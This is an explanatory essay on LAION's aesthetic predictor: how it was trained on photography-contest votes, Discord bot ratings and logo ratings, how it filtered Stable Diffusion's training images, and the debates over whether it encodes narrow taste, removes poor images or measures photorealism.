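# The LAION aesthetic predictor and what it taught image models

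## How LAION came to score billions of images for beauty

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor V2 is a small statistical model that estimates how much people would like an image, on a scale from 1 to 10. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets for machine learning, released it in 2022 after using it to score 2.37 billion images from the web. The first version of Stable Diffusion, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures, learned largely from images that the predictor had scored above 5. Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher who founded LAION in 2021, made the predictor on his own, as Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*.

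### What an image generator takes from its data

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means that it makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise bit by bit. Its developers train it on a very large number of images with captions, and the training repeats a single exercise. The training program takes one image and its caption, mixes a random amount of noise into the image, and has a neural network predict what noise went in. It then adjusts the network to make the next prediction a little better. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design on which Stable Diffusion builds. They first compress each image into a smaller grid of numbers, $z$, so that the network does not waste effort on detail that the eye barely notices. Training then makes this quantity as small as possible:

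$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, y)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ is the compressed image after $t$ steps of added noise, $y$ is the caption in numerical form, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of $\epsilon$. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the images and captions in the dataset and over random choices of $t$ and $\epsilon$. After training, the user's prompt replaces the caption, and pure noise replaces the noisy image.

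The formula has no term for beauty. Training improves the network's predictions about the images in the dataset. The average gives every pair the same weight, so a kind of picture that makes up a tenth of the dataset gets about a tenth of the training. The network learns a distribution, meaning which pictures tend to go with which captions. Anyone who removes pictures from the dataset changes that distribution without modifying the network.

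This can affect both what a model can draw on request and what it draws when the user leaves the matter open. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, measures the two separately. A user who types "A table in a living room" has not chosen a material or a color, so the model has to supply both. The researchers wrote 930 such open prompts for 30 kinds of everyday object, along with more than 14,000 prompts that name a specific attribute. For one model whose training images they knew, they found a correlation of 0.85 between the diversity of the training images and the diversity of what the model drew by default. This correlation is strong, but it comes from a single proprietary model, and the benchmark leaves out pictures of people. In some cases, more training examples of an attribute did not bring more variety in the output.

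What a model can draw on request seems to depend on the data too. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) looked for the number of training images at which Stable Diffusion starts to imitate a face or an artist's style. They drew up four lists of 400 names each (celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists), estimated how many training images there were for each name, and generated 1,000 pictures per name. When they sorted the names by frequency, the resemblance between generated and real images jumped between 200 and 600 training images, depending on the domain and the version of the model. A cleaner experiment would train many models that differ only in the number of training images for one artist, but the researchers estimated that this could cost $10 million for a single name. They instead compared different names within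 finished models and assumed that, apart from frequency, names on the same list differ little in ways that matter, so the exact range deserves some caution. *Selecting Fine-Tuning Examples by Quizzing VLMs* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which current models draw "a bird" well but tend to blur "a Mountain Bluebird" or get it wrong, and ties the gap to the uneven make-up of training data.

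So a filter that removes nearly every example of a style might leave the model unable to imitate that style. A milder filter, which removes more of some kinds of picture than others, would mostly change what the model draws when the prompt is vague.

### LAION-5B and CLIP

Before 2022, only a few companies had billions of captioned images, and they did not share them. LAION set out to change this with LAION-5B, which Beaumont (2022) announced on 31 March 2022. It is a list of 5.85 billion web addresses of images, each with a piece of text. LAION took both from Common Crawl, an organization that has archived public web pages since 2008. The text is the image's "alt text", which web authors put into a page's code for when the image cannot appear. A screen reader may read it aloud to a blind visitor, and a search engine may use it to index the page. Hardly anyone writes alt text with image generators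 in mind. One random sample in the dataset's paper, *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), is "Blue Beach Umbrellas, Point Of Rocks, Crescent Beach, Siesta Key -Spiral Notebook", which looks like the name of a product in an online shop.

Much alt text has little to do with its picture, so LAION needed an automatic way to throw out bad matches. It used CLIP, which OpenAI had released in 2021. CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for texts, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two networks together on 400 million images with accompanying text. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, they adjusted the networks to move each image's embedding closer to that of its own text and away from those of the other texts.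 Cosine similarity measures this closeness, and equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

After this training, a photograph of a dog in the snow has an embedding close to that of the words "a dog in the snow" and to those of other photographs of snowy dogs. The individual numbers in the list have no names or obvious meanings, but together they hold enough information about the picture for Radford and colleagues to build strong image classifiers by putting only a linear model, essentially a set of weighted sums, on top of the embeddings.

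LAION compared the CLIP embedding of every image with that of its alt text and dropped English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. Staff chose these cut-offs by looking at test results. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. The resulting dataset, LAION-5B, had 2.32 billion pairs in English, 2.26 billion in other languages, and 1.27 billion whose text was too short or odd for the software to identify a language. The filter measured how well images matched their text, not how good they looked. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that it may have carried CLIP's biases into the dataset, and that outsiders cannot easily assess those biases because OpenAI never published CLIP's training data.

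They also described LAION-5B as unfinished and strongly recommended using it only for academic research. They tagged most of the questionable material instead of deleting it, and left users to decide whether to use it. Each entry came with estimates of how likely the image was to carry a watermark and how likely it was to be unsafe.

LAION computed embeddings for the entire dataset with a larger version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, which represents each image as 768 numbers. The job took a week on 32 high-end graphics processors, and LAION put the results online for anyone to use. People could then try new ways of sorting the images without downloading or processing them. An aesthetic score is a weighted sum of the 768 numbers, which takes very little computation, even for several billion images.

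### From 5,000 ratings to Stable Diffusion

The idea of sorting images by beauty started with a few thousand ratings. John David Pressman ran a bot that generated images for users of the chat platform Discord, had those users rate the results, and gave LAION an early batch of the ratings. Schuhmann and colleagues thank him for it and say the original purpose was to select LAION images for further training of GLIDE, an older image generator from OpenAI.

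In *LAION-Aesthetics*, Schuhmann (2022) describes training a linear model, Predictor V1, on about 5,000 of these images and their ratings (LAION puts the number at 4,000 on its dataset page). The model used an image's CLIP embedding to predict how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" LAION then applied it to nearly all of LAION-5B, about 5.5 billion images according to the counts on the dataset page. V1 learned only from ratings of AI-generated images, but LAION used it to score images from ordinary web pages.

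LAION published two subsets from the top of this ranking, one of about 8 million images scoring above 8 and one of 120 million scoring above 7. By LAION's own counts, only about 55 million images with English text scored above 7, so the larger subset must include images from the other two parts of LAION-5B. Schuhmann's description of both subsets as English-language therefore cannot be right for the larger one.

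LAION intended these subsets for training image generators. After looking through samples, it judged that all images scoring above 5 were aesthetically good, and that those below 5 were useful for training models like CLIP but of limited use for training generators. The dataset page describes no experiment with a generator to support this judgment. Stable Diffusion later used the same cut-off of 5, but by then the scores came from a different model trained on different ratings.

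That model was V2, whose code repository dates from 25 June 2022 according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Encouraged by the first results, Schuhmann pooled three sets of ratings: a larger batch from Pressman's bot, votes from a photography contest site, and scores that LAION volunteers had given to logos. He tried several more complicated networks, then returned to a linear model. Some of the alternatives had slightly smaller errors on the ratings, but he found the linear model's rankings of LAION's images the most appealing, so his own taste influenced the predictor along with any preferences in the ratings.

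LAION used V2 to score the 2.37 billion images with English captions, then created nested subsets with minimum scores from 4.5 to 6.5. It gave these to the CompVis team led by Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, who used the 5+ subset, about 600 million images, to train Stable Diffusion 1. According to Rombach and Esser's model card, *Stable Diffusion* on Hugging Face, the earliest stages of training used LAION images without any aesthetic cut-off, and later stages used the filtered images.

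Stability AI, which had helped pay for LAION's computing, offered Stable Diffusion to researchers on 10 August, according to the news site ActuIA. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the company said it had trained the model over the previous month on a subset of LAION-5B chosen for how "beautiful" the images were. It credited the underlying ratings to the model's alpha testers, leaving out the contest photographers and the logo raters. Schuhmann published his own account of the predictor on 16 August, and the model's public release followed on 22 August. By the end of the month, the programmer Willison (2022) and the writer Andy Baio had made 12 million records from the 6+ subset searchable, so that people could look up which artists, celebrities and websites were in it. This early outside look at what the filter had let through came after the model was already in public use.

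Developers did not commonly tune image generators on people's choices between generated pictures until 2023. In January of that year, *Collaboration Between LAION and the Stable Horde* (Thoukydidis and hlky, 2023) was still announcing plans to collect such choices from volunteers. The 2022 filter was therefore an earlier way for taste to enter these models. It was also less visible, because it acted on the images a model learned from and added no separate training stage that anyone would label as preference.

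It is less clear how much the preferences of a small group of raters shaped what these models learned. Their ratings influenced Stable Diffusion only through a predictor, which scored each image by a weighted sum of the values in its CLIP embedding, and a cut-off at a score of 5. The model had also trained on many unfiltered images before this filter was applied.

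## Three views of what the predictor did

People who have studied or built aesthetic predictors give three accounts of what LAION's filter did. Critics from the arts and from AI ethics think it trained image generators to favor a small group's taste. The people who made the predictor and similar ones describe it as a lightweight tool for keeping poor pictures out of training data. The most recent account is that the score mostly reflects a property of the image itself, such as how much it looks like an undamaged photograph, and has less to do with anybody's taste. Each argument can be broken down into a few premises that readers can check, although its proponents don't set it out in numbered steps.

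### A few people's taste

The critics' argument runs roughly like this:

1. A rating of how much someone likes an image depends on that person as well as on the image.
2. The ratings behind the predictor came from a small and fairly uniform group, mostly English-speaking hobby photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.
3. LAION used the predictor to extend those ratings to 2.37 billion images that the raters had never seen, and offered the result as a measure of quality in general.
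4. Stable Diffusion's developers used the scores to choose what the model learned from.
5. An image generator tends to reproduce the make-up of its training images.
6. So the taste of a few people influenced the pictures that everyone else gets.

Caldas Vianna, in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste* (2023), draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that people's tastes depend on their upbringing and education and reveal their social position. Bourdieu called the knowledge and habits that earn a person standing "cultural capital". Caldas Vianna applies this to the people who rate images online. To vote, they need a computer, an internet connection and an interest in computer-made art, and he thinks the filter passes on the taste that goes with this background. He adds that most of them were already interested in synthetic images and knew where to vote. That fits the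 users of John David Pressman's Discord bot but not the contest photographers, who had voted by 2012, long before programs like Stable Diffusion existed.

*Models All The Way Down*, a visual essay by Buschek and Thorp that the research project Knowing Machines published in 2024, puts more weight on how LAION built its datasets. Buschek and Thorp calculate that someone who looked at every image in LAION-5B for one second, as a full-time job, would need 781 years. LAION therefore had to select images using models and numerical cut-offs, which they call "curation by statistics". When LAION compared images with their alt text, a threshold just 0.01 higher would have removed another 937 million pairs. Buschek and Thorp also object that each model in the chain depends on an earlier one and can inherit its blind spots, as the predictor could from CLIP.

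Buschek and Thorp argue that a very small number of people can have an outsized influence on what counts as appealing in a system like this. They name a handful of "esoteric nerds", echoing Pressman's description of his users, and a 65-year-old mechanical engineer in Wisconsin, apparently one of the contest site's busiest reviewers. The engineer is a weak example, because photographs in AVA have about 200 votes on average and no single reviewer could have moved a photograph's rating by much. Their point holds better for the bot's images, most of which had only one rating. Buschek and Thorp also call the subset of 600 million images the smallest that LAION released, although LAION lists subsets as small as 625,000.

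Averaging the votes is a separate worry, which a much broader group of raters would not remove. Itävuori's *The Computational Approach to Aesthetics* (2025) describes how researchers used to program computers with explicit rules about beauty, such as good contrast or placing the subject a third of the way across the frame. Most now collect scores from many people and train a network to predict the average. If half the voters give a photograph a 9 and the other half give it a 2, its average is 5.5, the same as a photograph everyone finds passable. Itävuori compares the predictor to a "virtual connoisseur" with median taste. He considers it deeply conservative and cites Van Gogh, whose work people derided during his lifetime and came to admire only decades after his death. A filter fitted to the opinions of Van Gogh's contemporaries would presumably have excluded his paintings.

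Itävuori says that researchers often remove divisive images from their training sets. He gives no evidence that LAION did this, and Taylor and colleagues report that LAION averaged the scores. He also thinks that the logic of Stable Diffusion would prevent new styles from emerging unless they conformed to existing tastes. That claim seems too strong for a model that had also trained on unfiltered images.

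His own evidence comes from research at Tate, the British art museum. He searched an aesthetic subset of eight million entries for images from Tate's website and found 354, including 32 works by J. M. W. Turner. Only nine of the 125 artists were women, though he notes that the selection largely mirrors Tate's collection. The subset's size and the score above 8 he quotes for one image match LAION's V1 release, which did not use the photographers' votes. His search therefore seems to have covered images that V1 selected, although his argument about the taste of hobby photographers applies to V2.

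Taylor and colleagues develop the taste view in the most detail. They describe three "gazes" in the predictor's scores, using film and art critics' term for the kind of viewer a picture seems to assume.

The *imperial gaze*, a term they take from the film scholar E. Ann Kaplan, means judging art by white Western standards. Their main evidence is that when they scored a large museum collection, the images above 6.5 were almost all by Western or Japanese artists. They attribute the Japanese exception to a centuries-old Western fascination with "eastern" art. This makes the interpretation hard to test, because the low scores of Islamic art and the high scores of Japanese prints both count as support for it. They also offer a plainer explanation for part of the pattern: the predictor scores flat, figurative pictures higher than photographs of objects. They acknowledge that the museum's own categories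 have a colonial history, since a single department covers Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania.

The *realist gaze* means judging a picture by how closely it imitates the visible world. Western critics long treated this as one of the main tests of good art, until modern artists turned away from it, often inspired by less realistic non-Western art. The predictor gives abstract and cubist paintings lower scores than realistic ones. Taylor and colleagues see a troubling precedent in the Nazis' exhibition of "degenerate art", which encouraged visitors to mock modern artists. They also cite research in which artists who use image generators most enjoyed glitches and surreal results, so a preference for realism may suit these users badly.

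The idea of the *male gaze* goes back to the critics John Berger and Laura Mulvey, who argued that Western paintings and films present women to please a male viewer. Taylor and colleagues found that among LAION's highest-scoring images, captions mentioned women more often than expected by chance and men less often. They connect this to Christoph Schuhmann, who again relied on his own "subjective taste" when he weighted the three sets of ratings equally. The caption counts suggest how often women appear in these images, but they reveal little about how the images present women, which was Berger and Mulvey's subject.

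Taylor and colleagues say that a high score can also do harm. The top subset draws heavily on independent artists and photographers, who did not agree to help train programs that may now take their work. The researchers also worry that adding more pictures of women to training data could make it easier to generate sexual images of them.

The critics' best-supported claim is that the raters were a narrow group, but this doesn't show that their ratings were unusual. If people in Lagos and Ohio dislike the same badly lit product photographs, a filter fitted to either group's ratings will remove much the same pictures. The taste view needs evidence that other people would have rated the images differently and that the predictor's scores reflect those differences.

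### A cheap tool for clearing out poor images

The makers wrote much less about all this, mostly in short announcements and code documentation. Their case looks something like this:

1. The web contains a great many images that hardly anyone would want an image generator to imitate.
2. Nobody can sort billions of images by hand.
3. A very simple model, fitted to people's ratings, can sort images much as a person would.
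4. LAION published the scores, the code and several subsets, and left users to choose a cut-off or ignore the scores.
5. The makers described the limits of their ratings and invited others to do better.
6. So the predictor was a useful first attempt, and its effects depended on what others did with it.

Buschek and Thorp agree that the images could not be sorted by hand, and their figure of 781 years supports this. The stated aims were modest. In the announcement he signed with his LAION colleague Romain Beaumont, Schuhmann describes the subsets as images "with high visual quality".

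Katherine Crowson (crowsonkb) states the purpose most plainly in *simulacra aesthetic models*. Crowson's models are closely related to the predictor and are also built on CLIP, but they were fitted only to the ratings from Pressman's bot. The documentation suggests using them to remove "obviously poor quality images" from a dataset before training. As evidence of how well they work, it shows a grid of 20 images that Pressman sorted from worst to best next to a grid sorted by the model. This gives some idea of what the models can do, but 20 images are very few, and Pressman was hardly an independent judge because he had run the bot that gathered the ratings.

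Users could choose among V2 subsets with six minimum scores. About half of the images with English captions passed the lowest, 4.5, and roughly one in 3,800 passed the highest, 6.5. With V1, LAION had also suggested that users could use the full set of scores for their own filtering "(or conditioning!)". Conditioning means training a generator on images of every quality, with each image's score as an extra input, so that users can later ask for high-scoring pictures. The generator can then still learn from unpopular kinds of pictures. Stable Diffusion's developers used a fixed cut-off instead.

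The makers were also fairly open about whose preferences they had collected. Taylor and colleagues quote Pressman's documentation for SAC, in which he warns that the participants were largely "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). Pressman had not surveyed his users but assumed that most lived in the United States and Europe. He described them as mainly open-source AI developers and enthusiasts, expected their ratings to lean towards science, fantasy and the "nerdy", and wrote that their preferences were not universal. According to Buschek and Thorp, he also admitted that a handful of users dominated the dataset.

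Schuhmann gives his caveats in a ten-minute video, which Taylor and colleagues found through an old message on LAION's Discord server. He encourages viewers to try other kinds of network, newer versions of CLIP and larger sets of ratings. He also asks for volunteers to redo the preparation of the training data, because he can no longer find his code for it. He calls the subject "an ongoing area of research". By January 2026, LAION had not released a successor.

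Buschek and Thorp have mixed feelings about this kind of openness. They credit LAION for publishing its datasets, which made their investigation possible. But they regard its warnings about imperfect labels as a convenient way to avoid responsibility, because LAION assumes that someone else will eventually fix the problem. They were writing about LAION's labels for watermarks and unsafe content, but their criticism also fits the predictor. Many people kept using it, and the improved version Schuhmann hoped for did not come from LAION.

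Two facts in the makers' own documents also fit poorly with the view that the predictor was a simple quality filter. First, Pressman (JD-P) says in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot* that he wanted the ratings for "Instruct-like" models that would steer AI-generated pictures towards what people prefer. "Instruct" probably refers to InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had tuned on people's judgments of its answers. The goal was to please people, which takes more than removing faulty images. Second, LAION's rating question asked people how much they liked an image, and someone might dislike a sharp photograph because its subject bores them.

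The other is that a cut-off of 5 removes about three quarters of the images with English captions. If it removed only obviously poor images, three quarters of those images would have to be obviously poor. The share of poor images might well be high, since LAION-5B contains 72 million pairs from a single slide-sharing site. Even so, Crowson's description fits a lower cut-off much better than the one Stable Diffusion's developers chose.

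### A measure of photographic realism

Taylor and colleagues appear on both sides of the next disagreement. Although they write about gazes, they also conclude that the predictor "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism" than as a measure of beauty. They suggest that this may come from the training data, about 60% of which consisted of contest photographs. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, a preprint from August by a researcher at Peking University, arrives at a related idea through a different kind of test. Put together, their case is this:

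1. If the score expressed a taste for people with lighter or darker skin, then changing only the skin in a photograph should raise the score in one direction and lower it in the other.
2. In photographs of real faces, making the skin lighter and making it darker both tend to lower the score.
3. Making the same change to everything except the skin lowers the score by a similar amount.
4. Across large collections of art, realistic pictures tend to score higher than abstract ones.
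5. So the score mostly follows how realistic and undamaged a picture looks, more than any opinion about which people or subjects are beautiful.

Xu calls the pattern in the altered photographs a "fidelity preference", because the original version scores near the top and changes in either direction lower the score. The changes outside the skin serve as a control. If the predictor had been responding to skin color in particular, those changes should have affected the score less.

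Xu cautions that changing skin lightness is not the same as changing apparent race, which also involves hair and face shape. The penalty also depends heavily on the kind of change, and blurring a whole photograph lowered the score about six times as much as altering the skin. Xu does not dispute Taylor and colleagues' findings about captions, art from different cultures, or how LAION made the predictor, because the experiment did not test them.

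Fidelity also differs from photorealism. Xu compared photographs with altered copies of themselves. A filter compares the scores of different pictures with a fixed cut-off, and LAION had no altered copies to compare them with. An abstract painting is as faithful to its own original as a photograph is, so a preference for unaltered images cannot explain why the painting gets a lower score. The evidence for that part of the argument comes from Taylor and colleagues' comparisons between artworks. Xu agrees that neither result implies the other, but considers it important support that two such different methods gave consistent results.

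*The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) quotes a finding that the predictor is "highly biased" towards pictures of women, blurry backgrounds and overly soft textures. Realism does not explain a preference for women, since a photograph of a man is just as realistic. The preference for soft textures is also puzzling, given how much blurring lowered the scores in Xu's experiment, but the two findings could both be right. Portrait photographers often blur the background on purpose, while blur across a whole face looks like a mistake. If so, the predictor has learned some conventions of attractive photography, which are a matter of taste.

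### Where the views fit together and where they part

Much of what these three views claim is compatible. The taste view is mainly about where the ratings came from, the makers' account is about what the tool was for, and the realism view is about what the scores respond to. Photographers who vote in contests may well prefer realistic, technically clean pictures, and a model fitted to their votes would then in effect measure photorealism. Taylor and colleagues believe roughly this, so they can call the preference a "realist gaze" and still agree with Xu about much of what affects the score.

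The views can also be right about different images. The cut-off might remove both a dark, grainy photograph of a shoe, which is the kind of image Crowson had in mind, and an abstract painting, which is the kind that worries Taylor and colleagues. How much each view explains depends on how many of the discarded images were of each kind.

In their stronger forms, however, the views cannot all be true. The disagreement comes down to five factual questions:

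1. **Would other people have rated the images very differently?** The taste view needs them to. The makers' account can survive a lot of disagreement about art, as long as most people recognize the same bad pictures.

2. **What raises or lowers the score?** A strong effect of subject matter or cultural origin, among pictures of equal technical quality, would support the critics. If blur, clutter and low resolution explain most of the differences, the makers' description is closer. The realism view predicts that a sharp, competent picture will still lose points when it looks unlike a photograph.

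3. **What kinds of image fell below 5?** Taylor and colleagues mostly examined a cut-off of 6.5, which very few images pass. Stable Diffusion's developers used a far more lenient one, so a bias that is severe at 6.5 could be mild at 5. The makers' account requires the discarded three quarters to be mostly poor images, with no kind of good picture losing much more than its share.

4. **Can anyone see the filter's effect in the finished models?** Stable Diffusion 1 had already learned from unfiltered images, so even a biased filter might have changed its pictures only a little. The best evidence would be a comparison between models that differ only in whether their developers applied the filter.

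5. **Did the effect last?** Buschek and Thorp extend their argument to Midjourney, a commercial image generator, and suspect that many other systems trained on LAION's data. If later developers dropped the predictor, the raters of 2022 had a brief influence on one family of models. If developers kept using it to select images for new datasets, those ratings could still affect generators whose makers have never heard of Pressman's bot.

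## Whose ratings the predictor was trained on

Schuhmann pooled three sets of ratings, for contest photographs, AI-generated pictures and logos. They came from different groups of people, who answered different questions. Some contest photographs have more than 500 ratings, while most of the AI-generated pictures and logos have only one.

Most of what outsiders know about this comes from Taylor and colleagues, who pieced it together from public sources: LAION's announcement, the pages that host the code and datasets, an academic paper on the contest photographs, and Schuhmann's video. They needed the video to find the logo ratings because LAION's announcement doesn't link to them, and a web search for the dataset's name only led back to the announcement and texts that mentioned it. They did not interview anyone, and they say they still don't know why Schuhmann chose these three datasets.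 It is also hard to check exactly how he combined them, since he has lost his code for preparing the data.

### Votes in photography contests

About 60% of the training images come from DPChallenge, an English-language website that holds digital photography contests. Each contest has a theme, and people usually get a week to submit a photograph and another week to vote. Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) turned part of the site's archive into AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis), a dataset for research on programs that judge or recommend pictures. It contains about 255,000 photographs from 1,447 contests. Each photograph has between 78 and 549 votes, with an average of 210.

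Murray and colleagues credit the votes to "hundreds" of amateur and professional photographers, which is probably far too low. Two years later, Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin (2014), in *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis*, counted 27,557 people who had commented on these photographs. Most of the comments date from the voting periods, when people could comment on a photograph only after scoring it, so many of the commenters must have voted too. Voters didn't have to be photographers, either. According to DPChallenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, last updated in August 2003, anyone with a free account could vote in the open contests without submitting a picture. (Taylor and colleagues give 2006 as the year the site was founded, but this page shows that it is older.)

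DPChallenge took some care to keep the voting fair. It showed each voter the photographs in a different random order and ignored the votes of anyone who had scored fewer than 20% of the entries. People could not vote on their own photographs, and they could not see other people's votes until voting closed. The average score of a photograph in AVA is therefore a fairly reliable measure of what DPChallenge voters thought of it.

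However, DPChallenge's *Challenge Rules*, in a version from January 2004, asked voters to give a "bad" photo a 1 and a "good" photo a 10, and to keep the theme of the contest "in highest consideration". This differs from the question in LAION's announcement, which was how much they liked the image. Under DPChallenge's rules, a voter should give a beautiful sunset a low score in a contest about staircases, even if they liked it.

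Voters seem to have taken the themes seriously. Murray and colleagues measured how much voters disagreed about the entries in each contest. Of the 20 contests with the least disagreement, 11 were "free studies", in which photographers could submit whatever they wanted. The researchers think that when a contest has a specific theme, voters also disagree about how well each photograph fits it.

Average scores also varied by theme. A 2010 contest called "Skyscape" had 136 entries and an average score of 5.64, while "Fear", "Despair" and "Pain" all averaged about 4.8. Murray and colleagues suggest that themes like these bias voters towards lower scores. This is uncertain because photographers may also find despair harder to photograph well than the sky. The contest with the lowest average was "At Rest", which is not an unpleasant subject. Scores also depend on who enters, and two of the five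 highest-scoring contests were open only to previous award winners.

Whatever the cause, a model trained on these averages could learn to give gloomy pictures lower scores. A difference of 0.8 is large on the predictor's scale, where about 600 million of LAION's images score at least 5 and only 12 million score at least 6. AVA lists the contest for every photograph, so Schuhmann could have reduced the problem by comparing each photograph only with others from the same contest. Taylor and colleagues raise the same concern and report that he simply used the average scores.

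Murray and colleagues had warned about this kind of use. They wrote that researchers had long taken scores from photography websites at face value, and that without context "it is difficult to understand what the aesthetic classifiers really model". They therefore published the full distribution of votes for each photograph and the contest it was entered in. Among photographs with similar averages, they noticed that the ones that divided voters tended to be edgy or open to interpretation, while the ones voters agreed on tended to be conventional. They based this on looking at examples and did not test it statistically. One entry to a contest called "Faceless" had an average of 5.46 but a variance of 5.27, which they describe as very high. Judging from the comments, many voters found it funny and others may have found it rude.

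An average hides this disagreement, but averaging the votes does not in itself change what score a model learns to predict. Developers usually fit a linear model by making its squared errors as small as possible. Suppose that $n$ people give a photograph the votes $v_1, \dots, v_n$, with average $\bar v$ and variance $s^2$, and that the model predicts a score of $p$. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(v_j - p)^2 = (\bar v - p)^2 + s^2$$

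The model's prediction does not affect $s^2$, so the best prediction for this photograph is the same whether the model trains on the separate votes or on their average. The predictor gives each image only one number, so it could not have shown disagreement among voters even if Schuhmann had kept every vote. But averaging greatly reduced the weight of AVA's votes relative to the other ratings.

Neither the photographers nor the voters had agreed to have their pictures and ratings used this way. DPChallenge says at the bottom of its pages that photographers own the copyright to their pictures and that nobody may use them without permission.

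### Ratings from a Discord bot and a set of logos

Another 34% of the training images come from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC), a dataset John David Pressman collected with his Discord bot. Biderman writes in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* that it contains over 238,000 AI-generated images from more than 40,000 prompts, which users rated from 1 to 10 for aesthetic value. Taylor and colleagues count 146,372 images in the part used for the predictor, with an average of 1.2 ratings each. That comes to about 176,000 ratings, which matches the number of "image-rating pairs" Schuhmann gives in LAION's announcement. Buschek and Thorp seem to have misread this figure when they describe the 176,000 as the top-scoring images in SAC. A model trained only on the best pictures would have had little chance to learn what people disliked.

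There were 294 raters. The 50 most active gave 87.4% of the ratings, or roughly 3,000 each, and the other 244 gave about 90 each. Taylor and colleagues also write that a single person chose the majority of the ratings in SAC and LAION-Logos. The figures they cite show that most images had only one rater, not that the same person rated most of the images in both datasets.

The pictures came from generators that were primitive by later standards. The bot's code generates images with latent GLIDE, an earlier model from the CompVis group, and enlarges them with a separate program. Pressman, writing as JD-P, warns that this program "typically produces horribly artifacted upscales" and often ruins the image, though he thought it better than any other public upscaler he had tried. Biderman also lists Stable Diffusion among the models behind the dataset, and Taylor and colleagues mention an early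 version of it.

This makes the ratings harder to interpret. A user who gave a picture of a castle a 3 may have disliked castles, or may have marked it down because the castle was smeared and missing half a tower. The second kind of rating reflects the generator's flaws more than the user's taste. If many low ratings were of this kind, the predictor would have learned from SAC to recognize broken images. But photographs on the web usually have different defects from the output of a 2022 image generator, so it's unclear how well this skill would carry over to LAION-5B. The raters also belonged to the community that wrote the prompts, and some may have rated how well a picture matched its prompt.

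SAC has the clearest consent of the three datasets. Biderman reports that every user agreed to release their prompts, pictures and ratings into the public domain.

The last 6% of the training images are logos. LAION collected ratings for them so that the predictor could better judge images containing text. AVA could not have helped much with this, since DPChallenge's 2004 rules prohibited photographers from adding text to their entries. The same rules banned plain reproductions of existing artworks, including paintings and drawings. So although people later used the predictor to score paintings, its training data probably included very few.

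Eighteen LAION volunteers rated the logos. Taylor and colleagues count 26,730 images with an average of 1.48 ratings each, or about 2,200 ratings per volunteer. LAION's announcement mentions only 15,000 logos. The dataset may have grown after Schuhmann trained the predictor, but its one-sentence documentation doesn't explain the difference. The volunteers probably knew what their ratings were for. The logos came from LAION-5B, and their designers had not agreed to this use.

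### How much each rating counted

Schuhmann says in his video that, judging by his own taste, including each dataset once worked best. Taylor and colleagues call this weighting the datasets equally, but it gives each image equal weight, so a dataset with more images has more influence.

| | AVA | SAC | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
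| Average ratings per image | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
| Total ratings, approximately | 53.7 million | 176,000 | 40,000 |
| Raters | Unknown (27,557 people commented) | 294 | 18 |
| Raters consented | No | Yes | Yes |

The image counts, average numbers of ratings per image and details of consent come from Taylor and colleagues, and the rating totals are the counts multiplied by those averages. SAC and LAION-Logos supplied 40% of the training images but only about 215,000 ratings, or 0.4% of the total. An AVA vote, cast in a DPChallenge contest, was typically one of about 200 averaged for an image, while a SAC rating was usually the only one for its image. One SAC rating therefore had about as much weight as 175 AVA votes (210.1 divided by 1.2).

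This assumes that Schuhmann used each image once, with its average rating. He may instead have used each SAC rating as a separate example, and it's unclear which count of the logos is right. Depending on these details, the two smaller datasets made up between 39% and 46% of the training examples, so the conclusion does not change much.

This was not obviously a mistake. To learn what people like, a model needs many different pictures, and the 200th vote on a photograph adds very little to the first 199. If every vote had counted equally, AVA would have made up 99.6% of the training data and the other ratings would hardly have mattered. One person's rating is still a much less reliable guide to what people think than an average of 210 votes, so there is a good case for giving it somewhat less weight. But a factor of 175 would make sense only if the predictor could predict a photograph's average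 score almost perfectly from its CLIP embedding.

SAC may have had more influence than its share of the images suggests. A single rating can easily be a 1 or a 10, while averages of many votes stay closer to the middle, and 99.77% of AVA's photographs have an average between 2 and 8. Because the errors are squared, predicting extreme ratings correctly reduces the total error a lot. Whether this gives SAC more influence depends on why the ratings are extreme.

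If one user gives a picture a 9 and another gives a very similar picture a 3, the best prediction for both is a 6, and the two errors pull the model in opposite directions. Disagreement like this makes the fit less precise but doesn't pull it in a consistent direction. But if SAC's users consistently gave dragons an 8 and office buildings a 4, while the averages for two equally different subjects in AVA were only two points apart, each SAC image would pull about twice as hard on the model as each AVA image.

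The published figures don't show which of these is closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues report how much people disagreed about the same photograph, which differs from how much the average ratings vary between photographs. Taylor and colleagues don't report variances for SAC or LAION-Logos, and most images in those datasets had only one rater, so there is no disagreement to measure. Differences between people rating the same image should largely cancel out over 146,372 images, but the personal taste of someone who rated 3,000 of them would not. If the 50 most active SAC users rated a typical mix of its images, they alone determined the scores for about 30% of the predictor's training examples.

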